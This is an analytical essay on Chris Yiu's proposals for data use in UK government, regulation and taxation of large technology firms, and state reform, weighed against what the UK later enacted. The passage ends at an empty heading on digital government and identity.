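# Chris Yiu on digital government, technology regulation and AI policy

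## Yiu's career and the Policy Exchange reports on data in government, 2011-13

Chris Yiu is a British policy analyst who has worked for more than a decade on how governments should use digital technology and deal with the companies that make it. Yiu's views carry some weight. Cabinet Office ministers welcomed the early papers, the institute where Yiu later led technology policy advises governments directly, and Yiu now represents Meta, the owner of Facebook, which has a stake in what governments decide. The early papers also estimated that technology could save the state very large sums, and similar estimates have since been made for AI.

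Yiu worked as a civil servant at HM Treasury and in the Prime Minister's Strategy Unit, and as a consultant at McKinsey & Company, before running the digital government unit at Policy Exchange from 2011 to 2013. According to Policy Exchange's profile *Chris Yiu*, Yiu then became director of digital participation at the Scottish Council for Voluntary Organisations, which represents Scottish charities. After working as a general manager at Uber, Yiu joined the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change (TBI), initially as senior policy fellow for technology, according to FIPP's *The Tony Blair Institute for Global Change on making new technologies work*. Yiu rose to executive director at TBI, moved to Meta in 2023 and now directs Meta's public policy in Northern Europe. A 2026 speaker biography from the conference State of Open Con also lists Yiu as a member of TBI's board.

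Policy Exchange is a centre-right London think tank registered as an educational charity. It had close ties to the coalition government of 2010-15. The Tony Blair Institute for Global Change (TBI) is a non-profit that Blair, the former Labour prime minister, formed from several earlier organisations. It works with governments on reform and "the adoption of transformative technologies" (TBI, *TBI strengthens Asia-Pacific leadership with appointment of Andy Ratcliffe as Managing Director*, 2025).

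### The Big Data Opportunity

Yiu's work on data at Policy Exchange began with publishing it. In a paper called *A Right to Data*, Yiu argued that the public sector should give away all the non-personal data it holds, because other people could link it, analyse it and build things with it, with a gain to the economy that might run into billions of pounds. Ministers needed little persuading. Maude, in *Francis Maude speech to Policy Exchange*, counted almost 9,000 datasets already on the government's public data site by July 2012. (Francis Maude was the Cabinet Office minister in charge of government efficiency.)

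The state's use of its own data, including data about named people, was a harder matter. In *The Big Data Opportunity*, Yiu (2012) used the term "big data", then new in British policy, to mean very large datasets and the analysis of them for patterns. He drew attention with the claim that such analysis could save the UK public sector between £16 billion and £33 billion a year without cutting services.

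That range, £16-33 billion, is the sum of three others, which Policy Exchange set out in a press release carried by Wired-Gov. Running departments more efficiently would bring £13-22 billion, collecting more of the tax that people owe £2-8 billion, and reducing fraud and error in benefits £1-3 billion. Reaching £33 billion would require all three to reach their high figures.

The efficiency component makes up about four fifths of the total at the low end and two thirds at the high end. UK public spending was around £720 billion a year at the time, so Yiu was supposing that better use of data could free about 2% to 3% of it. That share doesn't sound unreasonable, but the examples that came with it were much smaller. One was to abolish the census and estimate the population from the electoral roll, council tax records and other registers, saving £500 million. Because the census is held every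 ten years, this comes to about £50 million a year, or less than 0.5% of the £13 billion. Another was to monitor airport queues in real time so that the Home Office could staff enough passport desks, which would help passengers but seems unlikely to save much money. Most of the efficiency saving had to come from improvements that nobody had yet identified.

The other two components, tax and benefits, can be roughly checked against an outside figure. Maude put the public sector's yearly losses from debt, fraud and error at £37 billion. Yiu's figures for tax and benefits total £3-11 billion, which implies recovering between a twelfth and just under a third of that amount. The categories don't match exactly, and the upper figure looks ambitious, but there were at least known losses to recover.

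Kelly Fiveash reported in *Big Data megaslurp ‘to save UK.gov £30 BILLION pa’, raves thinktank*, an article for the technology news site The Register, that the method behind the estimate came from the McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of Yiu's former employer, and that Yiu described the results as "necessarily broad-brush". Yiu applied this method to Britain rather than building the estimate from department accounts, so it is best read as a guess at the order of magnitude.

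To find the money, Yiu proposed an elite "Data Force" of data scientists reporting to the Prime Minister. The team would have the power to search departments' data for waste and propose ways to cut it, with a target of at least £1 billion of extra savings in its first year. The target was modest, at about a sixteenth of the low estimate, but it had the merit of being checkable after twelve months.

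Reporting to the Prime Minister was meant to get the team past departments that guard their data, but the team would still have had to work within the laws on data sharing. Maude said at the report's launch that 86 separate legal gateways governed the sharing of data on debt alone, between eight departments and local councils. He said officials were trying to rationalise them and wanted a single legal framework.

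Yiu paired the team with a "Code for Responsible Analytics", meant to build respect for privacy and civil liberties into its work. He argued that government should carry out an analysis only if it was ready to argue openly that it would benefit the public, and that politicians should judge how far to go by the privacy they would expect for themselves.

Fiveash thought the privacy passages were lip service, and pointed out that a Google executive, Rachel Whetstone, was one of Policy Exchange's trustees. Guy Herbert of NO2ID, a group that campaigned against identity databases, made a sharper objection in the same article. He complained that officials could not see why privacy mattered once someone offered "some vague assurance of 'public benefit'". The code is weak on this point because a department that asks for more data will believe it is serving the public benefit, and a test based on politicians'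 own expectations leaves the judgement with the people who want the savings.

Maude called the recommendations valuable and promised to look at them closely, but did not commit to adopting them. On privacy, he offered the government's own assurances, including a privacy expert on the board that oversaw data releases and a promise that there would be no central identity database. The Spectator's *The Whitehall monster would kill any data revolution* accepted Yiu's account of the inefficiency but doubted that the civil service would let anyone fix it.

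### Smaller, Better, Faster, Stronger

A year later Yiu turned from data to government as a whole. In *Smaller, Better, Faster, Stronger*, Yiu and Fink (2013) made fifteen recommendations for the parliament of 2015-20. (Sarah Fink was a research fellow in Yiu's unit.) They started from the argument that digital technology had forced film makers, shops and publishers to change or go out of business, but a government has no competitor that can close it down, so it can keep running on paper long after a company would have failed.

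The Crown Prosecution Service printed a million sheets of paper a day, according to Policy Exchange's summary of *Smaller, Better, Faster, Stronger*. When someone filled in a passport application online, the Passport Office printed the form and posted it back for a signature. Yiu and Fink wanted departments to stop using paper among themselves by 2020 and to offer public services only through digital channels unless a service needed a face-to-face meeting.

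One of the more inventive proposals was for the government to replace paper certificates with electronic proofs, for example of a driving licence or a birth. It would send the citizen a machine-readable document with a digital signature to show it was genuine. The citizen could then store the document anywhere and pass it to a bank or an employer. Out-Law News' *Government digital drive should include procurement of 'big data' expertise* reported that Yiu and Fink saw this as a way to ease the tension between joining up data and protecting privacy, because the citizen would control who saw what. This answers Herbert's objection better than the previous year's code did, at least for data that people carry themselves, but it does not address analysis that departments run internally.

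Yiu and Fink also wanted government to publish application programming interfaces (APIs), documented ways for one piece of software to use another, so that outside developers could build apps on top of public systems. The 2012 plan had relied on an in-house team, but they now proposed buying analysis from outside firms and paying by results. A firm that found a real saving in the data would keep a share of it, and the government would not pay up front for uncertain benefits. Four companies sponsored the research, including Microsoft and SAS, which sells analytics software. Yiu and Fink state that the conclusions are theirs alone.

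Policy Exchange announced savings of "as much as £70 billion by 2020" from ending paper and digitising, working with fewer staff in Whitehall, shopping around in procurement, and making more use of data. The £70 billion is a total over five years, and yearly savings would reach £24 billion only in 2020.

Yiu and Fink began the calculation with the civil service. Public sector productivity had grown by 0.6% a year from 1997 to 2012, and five more years at that pace would bring an improvement of about 3%. Productivity in comparable private work had grown faster, by 2.4% a year in professional services and 1.9% in administrative and support services. They applied the first rate to the middle and senior grades, about 30% of posts, and the second to the junior 70%, which gave a productivity improvement of roughly 11% by 2020. The difference of 8 percentage points was equivalent to 26,000 of the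 civil service's 380,000 full-time posts, worth about £600 million a year at median pay of £24,000.

The next step, an 8% saving on day-to-day departmental spending, is much bigger. That spending, excluding depreciation, was likely to be about £300 billion, so the saving would be £24 billion. If it builds up evenly over five years, the annual savings are £4.8 billion, £9.6 billion, £14.4 billion, £19.2 billion and £24 billion, a total of £72 billion.

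The £0.6 billion estimate for civil servants was worked out with some care, but the saving becomes forty times larger when the same percentage is applied to nearly everything departments spend. The £300 billion includes procurement and grants to local councils, and a productivity gap in office work is not an obvious guide to how much cheaper a road or a hospital contract could be. Yiu and Fink took this step "for sake of argument" and called the analysis "highly stylised", but the headline did not include that caution.

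The calculation also leaves out technology. It shows what would follow if the public sector improved as fast as private firms, for whatever reason. It gives no separate figures for the four advertised sources, because the authors thought the recommendations too dependent on one another to cost separately, and it does not deduct the cost of new systems. Assuming private-sector rates of improvement is also optimistic given the authors' opening argument that governments are slow to change because they face no competition.

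The government expected far smaller savings. Its digital strategy aimed to save about £1.7 billion a year by moving transactions online, with £600 million of that going to citizens. The 2013 figure of £24 billion should not be added to the 2012 one, because it covers much the same savings as the earlier £13-22 billion for efficiency. Yiu and Fink treated reductions in fraud and unpaid debt as additional to the £24 billion.

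Praise came mostly from people who were already running the programme. Maude and the head of the Government Digital Service, the Cabinet Office team behind the GOV.UK website, both gave endorsements, and a former adviser to the Prime Minister wrote the foreword. Justine Stephen, a researcher at the Institute for Government, was less close to the programme. As a former consultant, she was "always somewhat sceptical" of promises that government could save billions by doing one thing, but she thought much of the underlying analysis was sound, especially the point that the main obstacles were people and culture. The survey that Yiu and Fink commissioned from the pollster YouGov gives that point some support and complicates the case for new equipment. Only 51% of public sector staff thought their leaders understood what tools they needed, but 78% said they had the tools to do their job efficiently.

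### Government data after the reports

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *The big data dilemma* (2016) found that Britain led the world in open data, the subject of Yiu's first paper. The committee was much less impressed by the use of data inside government. It found that departments still kept their data in silos, that the quality of the data needed auditing, and that the shortage of digital skills was approaching a crisis. The Royal Statistical Society's witness said that the Office for National Statistics could not easily get data from the tax authority or the work and pensions department, which would have been a serious problem for any attempt to replace the census with existing records.

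One of Yiu's ideas was clearly in use at the tax authority, which was analysing 800 million card payments a month and matching them with other data to decide where to look for unpaid tax.

The health service became the test case for the privacy objection. In 2013 NHS England began care.data, a programme to extract and link patients' records for research and planning. Family doctors protested loudly, the programme stalled, and the committee thought it had set back the use of health data generally. A similar scheme in Scotland went better because its organisers had worked out the process with patients. The committee wanted a standing Council of Data Ethics to deal with such conflicts, which would be a stronger safeguard than a code that ministers apply to themselves.

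In its reply, which the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published that April, the government agreed that more needed to be done and pointed to a consultation on new powers to share data on fraud, debt and statistics. Maude had described the same legal complications four years earlier. The government also mentioned that 20 of its analysts had completed a training scheme for data scientists, which fell well short of an elite team working alongside the Prime Minister.

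Money was part of the reason for the delay. A later committee, on public administration, found that the department that collects data often bears the cost of sharing it while other departments benefit. The committee wanted the Treasury to remove that cost. Civil Service World's *Ministers reject MPs’ proposals on cross-department data sharing* reported that ministers declined and said they were developing something more comprehensive. Yiu had estimated savings for the public sector as a whole, and such savings can be real without giving any single department a reason to pursue them.

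None of the published reactions included a check of Yiu's estimated savings. Maude welcomed the recommendations but did not vouch for the numbers, and Stephen was sceptical of this kind of work but did not redo the calculations. The science committee used a different estimate, from the Centre for Economics and Business Research, which had put the value of big data at about £20 billion for central government and £14 billion for healthcare over the five years to 2017. The combined total is about £7 billion a year, less than half of Yiu's lowest figure. The two estimates cover different things, so the gap doesn't refute Yiu, but it shows how much the results depend on the method. The committee also cited a consultants' estimate of between £16 billion and £66 billion a year for the NHS alone.

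Checking afterwards would be even harder, because the 2013 savings are given for a whole package, with no separate figures for its parts. Yiu and Fink had found the same problem in their history of government websites. Directgov, Business Link and the Government Gateway had together cost about £480 million, and the National Audit Office could not work out whether the money was well spent because the departments responsible had not routinely measured the benefits.

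## A new regulator for large technology companies, 2017-18

By 2017 Yiu had moved to TBI and was writing about the companies that make digital technology as well as the government departments that use it. Yiu's first paper there set out a broad programme for Britain, including one short proposal about large technology firms. A year later Yiu expanded that proposal into a plan for a new kind of regulator.

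### Technology for the Many

In the Tony Blair Institute's *Technology for the Many* (2017), Yiu described technology policy as one of the biggest gaps in what politicians were offering "across the political spectrum", but did not discuss each party separately. Tony Blair did so in *Tony Blair Foreword* (2017), writing that the push behind technology policy under David Cameron and George Osborne had faded and that Labour's programme felt like 1960s industrial strategy. He admitted that both parties had plans for broadband and for helping the technology sector, so his complaint was mainly about ambition. On the Labour side, LabourList's *Blair’s think tank points the way for how Labour can use tech* (2017) took the criticism well and urged the party to examine the suggestions carefully.

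Yiu made thirteen proposals, some of which continued work begun at Policy Exchange. The electronic proofs of 2013 became a digital identity that people would keep in a wallet on their phone. They could show that they were over 18 without giving their date of birth, and the government would not need a central database. Yiu also wanted to put licences and permits on a public digital ledger, but opposed using the same technology to track how people spend their welfare payments because it would bring surveillance and stigma.

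Other ideas were new. The state would pay up front for training at any age and recover more of the cost from those who went on to earn the most. A public corporation would build a national fibre and mobile network, and private companies would compete to sell services over it. Taxes on carbon, congestion, land and sugar would pay for tax cuts for people on lower incomes. Yiu also wanted a new Department for Digital and Technology, run by a cabinet minister, and an independent Office for Policy Simulation to let officials test a policy on a computer model before trying it on the public.

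The most surprising proposal was a personal account manager for every citizen, to help with things like school places and care for elderly relatives. Yiu expected officials to fill these posts as automation freed them from routine work. If each manager looked after 1,000 people (a hypothetical caseload), a population of about 66 million would need about 66,000 managers. That is more than a sixth of the 380,000 civil service posts Yiu and Fink had counted in 2013, when they were looking for ways to run Whitehall with fewer people.

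Yiu said the proposals were at an early stage and gave no costs for them. This was more cautious than the £70 billion headline of 2013, but it left outsiders with no cost estimates to check.

Yiu proposed that the largest technology firms should have public interest obligations. He compared them to the largest banks, which regulators already treat differently from small ones because their failure would damage the whole economy. The obligations might cover acquisitions, fair access to platforms and data, and openness about how the firms make decisions. Yiu did not say who would enforce these obligations.

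### The economics of large technology firms

Yiu answered that question in the Tony Blair Institute's *A New Deal for Big Tech* (2018), which starts by explaining why these firms grow so large.

An online business spends heavily before it has any customers and very little on each one it adds. The internet has made it almost free to produce another copy, find and deal with a customer, and deliver the product. A hypothetical app that costs £100 million to build and nothing to supply would cost £100 per user with one million users, but £1 per user with 100 million. The larger firm can therefore charge less than a small rival, or charge nothing and sell advertising.

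Network effects add to the advantage. A social network is more useful when more of your friends are on it. In ride-hailing, the effect runs between two groups, because more riders attract more drivers, which shortens waiting times and attracts still more riders.

Yiu concluded that firms often get big because they have pleased their customers, and that policymakers should accept scale rather than fight it. This argument depends largely on how easily customers can leave. Yiu wrote that the cost of switching "can be trivial" and that people often use several competing apps. That seems right for ride-hailing but is much less true of social networks, where people who leave also leave their friends behind. Yiu acknowledged elsewhere in the paper that European data protection law stopped people from taking their map of contacts to a rival.

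Yiu also objected to lumping all large technology firms together, and divided them into platforms, aggregators and infrastructure businesses.

A platform is a shared technical base, such as Android or Windows, that others use to build products or services. Its owner has an incentive to lock customers in and to give its own products better access than competitors' products.

An aggregator is a firm, such as a search engine or social network, whose power comes from owning the relationship with users. Yiu took the term from the technology analyst Ben Thompson. Users choose an aggregator freely, so it is more likely to harm the suppliers and advertisers who need to reach them. It may also harm small companies that it buys before they can become rivals.

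Infrastructure businesses rent out services, such as cloud computing, that their customers would otherwise have to build. The largest need data centres worldwide. A few of them may compete hard with one another while the cost keeps everyone else out.

Yiu thought the hardest problems came from companies that combine these roles. The owner of an app store can see which apps sell well and then build the same features into its own operating system.

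Yiu thought the usual remedies were weak. Price controls achieve nothing when a product is free. Splitting a service into competing parts can make each part less useful, and separating a company's businesses can cut off the money that pays for expensive networks. Public ownership would only transfer the power to someone else.

Yiu was also sceptical of compulsory interoperability, which would require competing services to work with each other, so that a post on one social network could appear on another. Railways can share track because track changes slowly, whereas even the status update had changed enormously in a few years. Yiu feared that a fixed standard would limit innovation and help the incumbents. APIs might work better, but they need updating and create their own security problems.

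### How the regulator would work

Yiu instead proposed a "next-generation regulator", a single expert body that would hold large technology firms to account. In an interview for the Internet Society's *Future Thinking* (2019), Yiu argued against leaving the job to existing regulators because they lacked people who understood how internet companies operate. The same issues were also coming up in one industry after another, Yiu said, so a regulator for a single industry would see only part of them.

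Yiu wanted technology firms to be free to act first and answer for it afterwards, whereas financial regulators often require permission first, as when a bank needs a licence to open. Governments would begin by consulting on a list of the values and responsibilities society expects of these firms. The regulator would then audit the firms' policies against the list and hold inquiries into matters of public interest. It would have an independent board, charge the firms a fee and pay enough to hire senior people from the industry.

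Yiu suggested, as a starting point for debate, that the regulator cover firms meeting any one of three thresholds: more than 50 million monthly users, more than $1 billion in annual revenue or a market value of more than $25 billion. Yiu wanted to keep the scope tight, but a firm would need to meet only one threshold. Twitter, with revenue of about $3 billion in 2018, would have qualified. Facebook (now Meta), which Yiu joined in 2023, would have met all three.

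The firms would have to consult users, governments and civil society on their community standards, enforce the standards consistently, and report on what went wrong. They would also have to consider the wellbeing of users and society when setting strategy.

A second group of duties concerned what users know. Firms would give people tools to search and export their data, a plain summary of what the firm had observed or inferred about them, and a clear explanation of how the service makes money. Users could look up the advertisements aimed at them. Political advertising would go into a public archive, and academics would get secure access to anonymised data.

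The regulator would presume good faith, but it could punish firms that were reckless or negligent. Yiu noted that a very large company may treat even a fine of billions of dollars as a cost of doing business, and so suggested tougher options as well. The regulator might appoint independent directors to a company's board, or stop the company operating in a market, temporarily or permanently.

In return, Yiu proposed that the regulator could create "safe harbours", in which a company could try out a solution to a social problem without taking on ever more legal liability. One of Yiu's examples was a gig-economy company that gives its workers more protection against risk without immediately having to treat them as employees. This would have suited Uber, where Yiu had been a general manager. The regulator would also recommend repealing obsolete laws, such as the Highway Act of 1835, which kept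 shared electric scooters off British streets.

Yiu made acquisitions an exception to the principle that companies could act first and answer for it later. A large technology company would need approval before buying a start-up that might become a competitor, and the regulator would refuse by default unless there was a compelling public interest in the deal. Yiu accepted that this would discourage some founders and investors who hope to sell early, but thought this acceptable if more start-ups survived to challenge the big firms. This is the strongest part of the plan, because it follows directly from the economics and companies would know what to expect.

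The rest is vaguer. A firm can't easily tell whether it has been negligent about "the best interests and well-being of users and society" until someone defines what it owes them, and Yiu left that to the consultation. The 2012 code for government data had a similar weakness, although this time an independent body would judge, rather than the politicians who wanted the savings.

Yiu hoped the United States and the European Union would set up parallel regulators and recognise each other's rulings. Blair (2018) put this transatlantic alliance at the centre of the plan in *Tony Blair’s Foreword to A New Deal for Big Tech*. Yiu thought Brexit might at least allow Britain a faster start.

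### The tax rule

Yiu also wanted the regulator to be able to move a large technology company into a different corporate tax system, which would divide the company's profits between countries in proportion to its active users in each. This would be a stopgap until governments agreed on wider reform.

A hypothetical company makes $10 billion in profit worldwide and has one billion users, 40 million of them in Britain. Britain has 4% of the users, so it could tax 4% of the profit, or $400 million. At the 2018 corporation tax rate of 19%, that would raise $76 million. If the company had previously reported only $50 million of profit in Britain, it would have paid $9.5 million.

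The rule is simple, and a company couldn't easily avoid it by moving its patents to Ireland. But it treats all users as equally valuable, which they aren't. If British users brought in $3 billion of the revenue, or 7.5%, dividing the profit in proportion to revenue would give Britain $750 million to tax instead of $400 million. Countries with many users who spend little would gain from Yiu's version.

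International agreement would also be difficult. Two governments could tax the same profit unless other countries adopted the rule. Yiu thought the rule would need at least a coalition of North American and European countries with harmonised tax rates, which would require the United States to give up some of its claim on its own companies' profits.

### Break-ups, interoperability and firmer rules

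Tom Watson, then Labour's deputy leader, wanted to go further than Yiu. ITPro's *Labour wants to create a regulator with the power to break up* reported that Labour planned a watchdog that could split up technology monopolies. According to The Week's *Labour pledges to break up tech giants where necessary*, Watson's example was Facebook's purchase of Instagram, which had dangerously concentrated users' data. He thought British competition law had not kept up.

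Yiu thought that mergers are hard to undo years later, so a regulator should stop the bad ones at the start. That is good advice for future acquisitions like Instagram, but it leaves Facebook still owning Instagram. Yiu also tolerated large companies on the basis that they had grown by pleasing their customers, whereas Facebook bought Instagram. Separating the two would not have cut a social network in half, since they were different apps. On this example Watson seems to have the better argument, and Yiu's own reasoning helps support it.

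The case for interoperability is that people stay with a service they dislike because everyone they know uses it. If they could still reach those people from another service, a newcomer would have a chance. Yiu's worry about freezing a design has some force for features that are still developing, but less for basic functions such as sending a text message or connecting a watch to a phone. Yiu was similarly doubtful about data portability, the right to take your data elsewhere, and told the Internet Society that checks on acquisitions might work better.

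Other critics want to leave the regulator less discretion. The EU's Digital Markets Act automatically applies a list of duties to the firms it covers. Yiu thought detailed rules worked well only in fairly stable markets. The British regime that followed is closer to Yiu's preference, but the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *KGI Public Comment CMA Google SMS Proposed Conduct Requirements* (2026) gives a reason to worry about it. The institute, a research centre at Georgetown University, told the regulator that its proposals for Google would fail because they did not address the causes of Google's market power.

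Views also differed on having a single regulator. The think tank Doteveryone (2018), whose research Yiu cited, called for an independent regulator about five months before Yiu did, but argued that no single regulator could secure accountability on its own.

### What the UK enacted

Parliament gave the work of Yiu's proposed regulator to existing bodies instead of creating a new one. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) runs the digital markets regime under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, and the tax authority collects a digital services tax.

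Some of these measures resemble Yiu's, but that is not evidence that he influenced them. Philip Hammond, the Chancellor, announced the digital services tax on 29 October 2018, three days before Yiu's paper came out. The CMA's regime follows the design set out in a review that the economist Jason Furman led for the Treasury. Yiu's paper cited a May 2018 blog post in which William Perrin of the Carnegie UK Trust was already asking who should regulate harm on social media. The Tony Blair Institute welcomed the government's white paper on online harms as "a strong foundation stone" in its unsigned paper *What next for online harms and regulation?* (2019), but this shows only that the institute approved of a plan the government had already published.

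The Online Safety Act is closest to Yiu's plan in the duties it sets for the largest services, which include applying their own terms consistently and publishing transparency reports. In other respects it is much stricter. Parliament decided the kinds of illegal content that services must tackle, added duties to protect children, and covered small services as well as large ones. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and can ask a court to block its service.

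Yiu would probably have disliked Ofcom's power under the Act to order a company to use approved technology to find child abuse material, even in private messages. Critics object that this can't be done without weakening encryption, and the 2018 paper criticised home secretaries who had asked technology companies to make encrypted messages both secure and readable by the government.

On competition, the CMA starts from a narrower group of companies than Yiu did. *How the UK’s digital markets competition regime works* sets the first test as turnover of more than £25 billion worldwide or more than £1 billion in the UK. The CMA must then show that the company has substantial and entrenched market power in a particular activity, and a position of strategic significance, before giving it "strategic market status". Yiu's thresholds measured only size, which is quicker to establish but is weak evidence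 of whether a company is doing any harm.

By November 2026 the CMA had designated Google in general search, and both Apple and Google for their mobile platforms, according to the CMA's *Promoting competition and innovation in digital markets*. In Yiu's terms, Google's search is an aggregator and the two mobile systems are platforms. The CMA has intervened less in infrastructure. Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions around* describes how the CMA put aside investigations of Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services that its own inquiry group had recommended. The CMA has since proposed to designate Microsoft for its business software, and its *Proposed decision* (2026) sets a deadline of 13 February 2027 for deciding.

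The Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *The UK's new digital markets regime* (2024) points out that designation automatically brings only the requirement to report mergers, and that the CMA designs the other requirements for each company. Yiu had wanted regulation that could match the speed of the internet, but the CMA took almost seventeen months from opening its investigation of Google search in January 2025 to imposing the first requirement in June 2026.

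The requirements deal with problems that Yiu had described. The CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026) requires Google to give publishers effective control over how it uses their search content in generative AI. The CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026) obliges it to rank ordinary search results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria. Both protect suppliers from an aggregator that controls access to their customers. A third requirement lets users move their data, as Yiu had wanted, but the CMA acknowledged that Google already offered a tool for this voluntarily.

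The CMA can also order a company to make its service work with a competitor's, or to sell part of its business, according to its *Summary of digital markets competition regime guidance* (2024). Yiu was reluctant to go that far. The CMA has begun more gently with Apple, by accepting a voluntary commitment. Developers can now request interoperable access to features of Apple's operating systems, according to the CMA's *Apple’s mobile platform*.

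The largest difference is on acquisitions. A designated company must tell the CMA before completing a merger worth £25 million or more that has a connection to the UK. The CMA then applies its normal merger rules, so it must find a competition problem before it can stop the deal. Yiu would have made the company show why the deal should go ahead. A young start-up may sell for less than £25 million, and the buyer then has no duty to report the deal under these rules.

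Unlike Yiu's rule, the digital services tax applies to revenue. As enacted in 2020, it takes 2% of what large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces earn from British users, after an allowance of £25 million. The invented company above, with $3 billion in British revenue, would pay about $60 million, compared with $76 million under Yiu's rule. If its worldwide profit fell by half, it would pay $38 million under Yiu's rule but still about $60 million under the digital services tax. Companies with very thin profit margins can choose a lower charge. The government gets a steadier income from the digital services tax, and it did not have to wait for other countries to agree on how to divide the profits.

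## Rebuilding the state and responding to Covid-19, 2019-22

Yiu's next long paper, the Tony Blair Institute's *Transforming Government for the 21st Century* (2019), returned to the subject of the Policy Exchange years, how government works. Yiu wrote it with Andrew Bennett, according to Dailey (2020), who listed it for the Public Sector Network. The paper is about state capability, which Covid-19 tested within a year. The term means a government's practical ability to make decisions, deliver services and respond to crises. Unlike the reports of 2012 and 2013, the paper has no headline figure for savings.

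### Funding teams in stages

Bennett and Yiu thought departments commit themselves too early. Officials write a detailed plan, the Treasury approves money for the whole project, and a separate group then has to deliver it. Greg Jackson, chief executive of the energy supplier Octopus Energy, told them that people who had spent two years getting a project approved were never going to admit it had failed.

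They wanted the government to start from a few national missions, an idea they took from the economist Mariana Mazzucato. A mission, such as her proposal for 100 carbon-neutral cities by 2030, sets a measurable goal and a deadline but leaves open how to get there. Ministers would direct research money, regulation and procurement towards these missions. Procurement mattered most because it was the largest, at about £284 billion in 2017/18. Applying the approach to a fifth of that spending would cover £56.8 billion, almost 32 times the fund Britain had set up for challenge-led research.

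Small teams from across government would do the work. In the paper's example of environment and clean growth, the Prime Minister's office and the cabinet minister closest to the subject would set up a scoping team, including policy officials, climate scientists, engineers, lawyers and people who had run services. The team would talk to farmers, energy companies, housing developers and others to find out which problems depended on which, then divide into new teams. One might run recycling programmes while another prepared for international climate negotiations.

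Suppose, with invented figures, that the recycling team asks the Treasury for £1 million to try a new collection scheme in two towns for six months. Under the old system it might have asked for £50 million to cover the whole country. After six months the team reports what happened to recycling rates. If they rose, the minister recommends expansion and the Treasury releases perhaps £5 million for ten more towns, with new teams to run them. If they didn't, the centre of government moves the people and the remaining money to something else, and the failure has cost £1 million. The minister champions a group of teams but doesn't control their budgets, so can't easily keep a weak one going.

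This is a good answer to Jackson's complaint, since people admit failure more readily when they have less at stake. The approach works best for services that a team can change easily, and Bennett and Yiu accepted that it wouldn't suit large construction projects or nuclear deterrence.

Accountability is a harder problem. Parliament holds ministers and senior officials responsible for what their departments spend, and a team with its own Treasury agreement doesn't clearly answer to either. Bennett and Yiu proposed regular "show-and-tell" meetings between teams and ministers, but these wouldn't settle who is responsible when something goes wrong. They also thought the teams might eventually replace departments altogether, which is a lot to expect of a model taken largely from the music-streaming company Spotify.

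The Tony Blair Institute later narrowed the idea. *Reconfiguring the State for the Internet Era* (2020) kept the teams for policy work but proposed a different model for service delivery, which employs 85% of civil servants in the five largest departments. The institute named no author for the paper, so it is safer not to credit Yiu. Under the new delivery model, charities and companies would compete to offer services built on the state's systems. Citizens Advice, for example, might offer a better way to claim Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. The risk is that the people who most need help are often the least able to choose between providers.

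### Software as public infrastructure

Bennett and Yiu wanted the state to act as a platform that outside organisations could build on, as Apple does for app developers. Each new public service would publish an API unless there was a good reason not to, such as national security. Yiu had already asked for APIs in 2013, but the idea of using access as a means of control was new. A company that broke the government's rules could lose its connection to the state's payment or identity systems.

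The paper also proposed moving data functions from departments to a central digital body. This body would also take on technology policy under a cabinet minister, much like the department Yiu had proposed in 2017.

The main proposal was for digital identity, which built on the electronic proofs of 2013 and the phone wallet of 2017. An app would create two linked numbers, a public key to share and a private key that would never leave the phone. To prove the right to work, a user would send the relevant authority their claim, their public key and a scan of a supporting document. The authority would check the claim and send back a digitally signed statement, as in the 2013 plan. The user would then show the statement to an employer and use the private key to prove that it was theirs.

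Like the 2017 version, this design needs no central government database, but Bennett and Yiu also wanted the system to be mandatory, though free, so that enough people would use it. Storing the data on a phone doesn't address the objection to having to hold an identity at all. Phone storage is also awkward for people without the technology, and the paper noted that roughly 10% of British adults had not used the internet in the previous three months.

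Bennett and Yiu thought the system could help control immigration, but warned against letting the NHS share patient data with the Home Office for immigration enforcement. A technical design can't guarantee that later governments won't share the data for this purpose.

### Progressives, populists and destiny

In *The New Progressive Agenda* (2020), Blair and Yiu extended the argument beyond Britain. They wrote that every country needs much the same systems for identity, payments and data, so governments should build them once and let any country adapt them. Entrepreneurs would offer alternatives to existing public services, and responsibility would move more freely between neighbourhoods, cities, regions and national institutions. The essay is closer to a manifesto than a plan, and doesn't explain who would pay for the shared software or fix it when it broke.

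Yiu's follow-up, *State your intentions*, contrasted progressives with rival "tech-populists", who also understood technology and wanted radical reform of government. Yiu thought the two groups differed in the culture they would create. Progressives would build systems for others to use and work through disagreements constructively, whereas populists would court conflict, push out career officials and weaken accountability for the sake of speed. Yiu named nobody, but the description of populists fits Dominic Cummings, Boris Johnson's chief adviser until November 2020.

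Yiu conceded that the populists were right about the need for more scientific expertise and better use of data, and thought it would be a serious mistake to defend existing institutions just because populists attacked them. This is persuasive as political advice, but if the two sides differ mainly in culture, the safety of a strong digital centre depends on who runs it, and the 2019 plan would give control of it to whoever won the next election.

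Two writers in the New Statesman objected to this way of thinking. Both were answering Blair rather than Yiu, but their criticism also applies to the joint essay. Thomas (2021), in *In Blair-world, tech is the bright new progressive cause*, argued that Blair had replaced globalisation with technology as the force that people must adapt to or be left behind. Blair had said in 2005 that debating globalisation was like debating whether autumn should follow summer. Thomas pointed out that an earlier period of globalisation had risen and fallen between the 1870s and the early 1930s, so it was not inevitable. She also thought Blair was neglecting the biggest change under way, the attempt to replace fossil fuels.

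In *Tony Blair’s technophilia is a dead end for the left*, Pabst (2022) argued that replacing people with machines takes away their agency and dignity, and that Blair's wish to send 70% of young people into higher education undervalued practical and caring jobs.

The essays' best answer is Blair and Yiu's claim that technology can make society more equal if it is "properly managed", which means that governments have choices and can make bad ones. Yiu's contrast with the populists depends on the same point, since two governments with the same technology could end up with very different states. The joint essay also gives net-zero emissions its own section, so Thomas's complaint about energy applies less to it.

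Still, the critics have a case. Yiu wrote in *State your intentions* that the focal points of policy "flow directly from the technologies and networks that define the modern world". Blair and Yiu wanted people to "lean in" to changes in work rather than try to prevent them. That leaves voters to choose how to adapt to a particular change, with little say over whether it should happen, and Pabst's care workers might reasonably want a say in both.

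### What the UK did about digital government and identity

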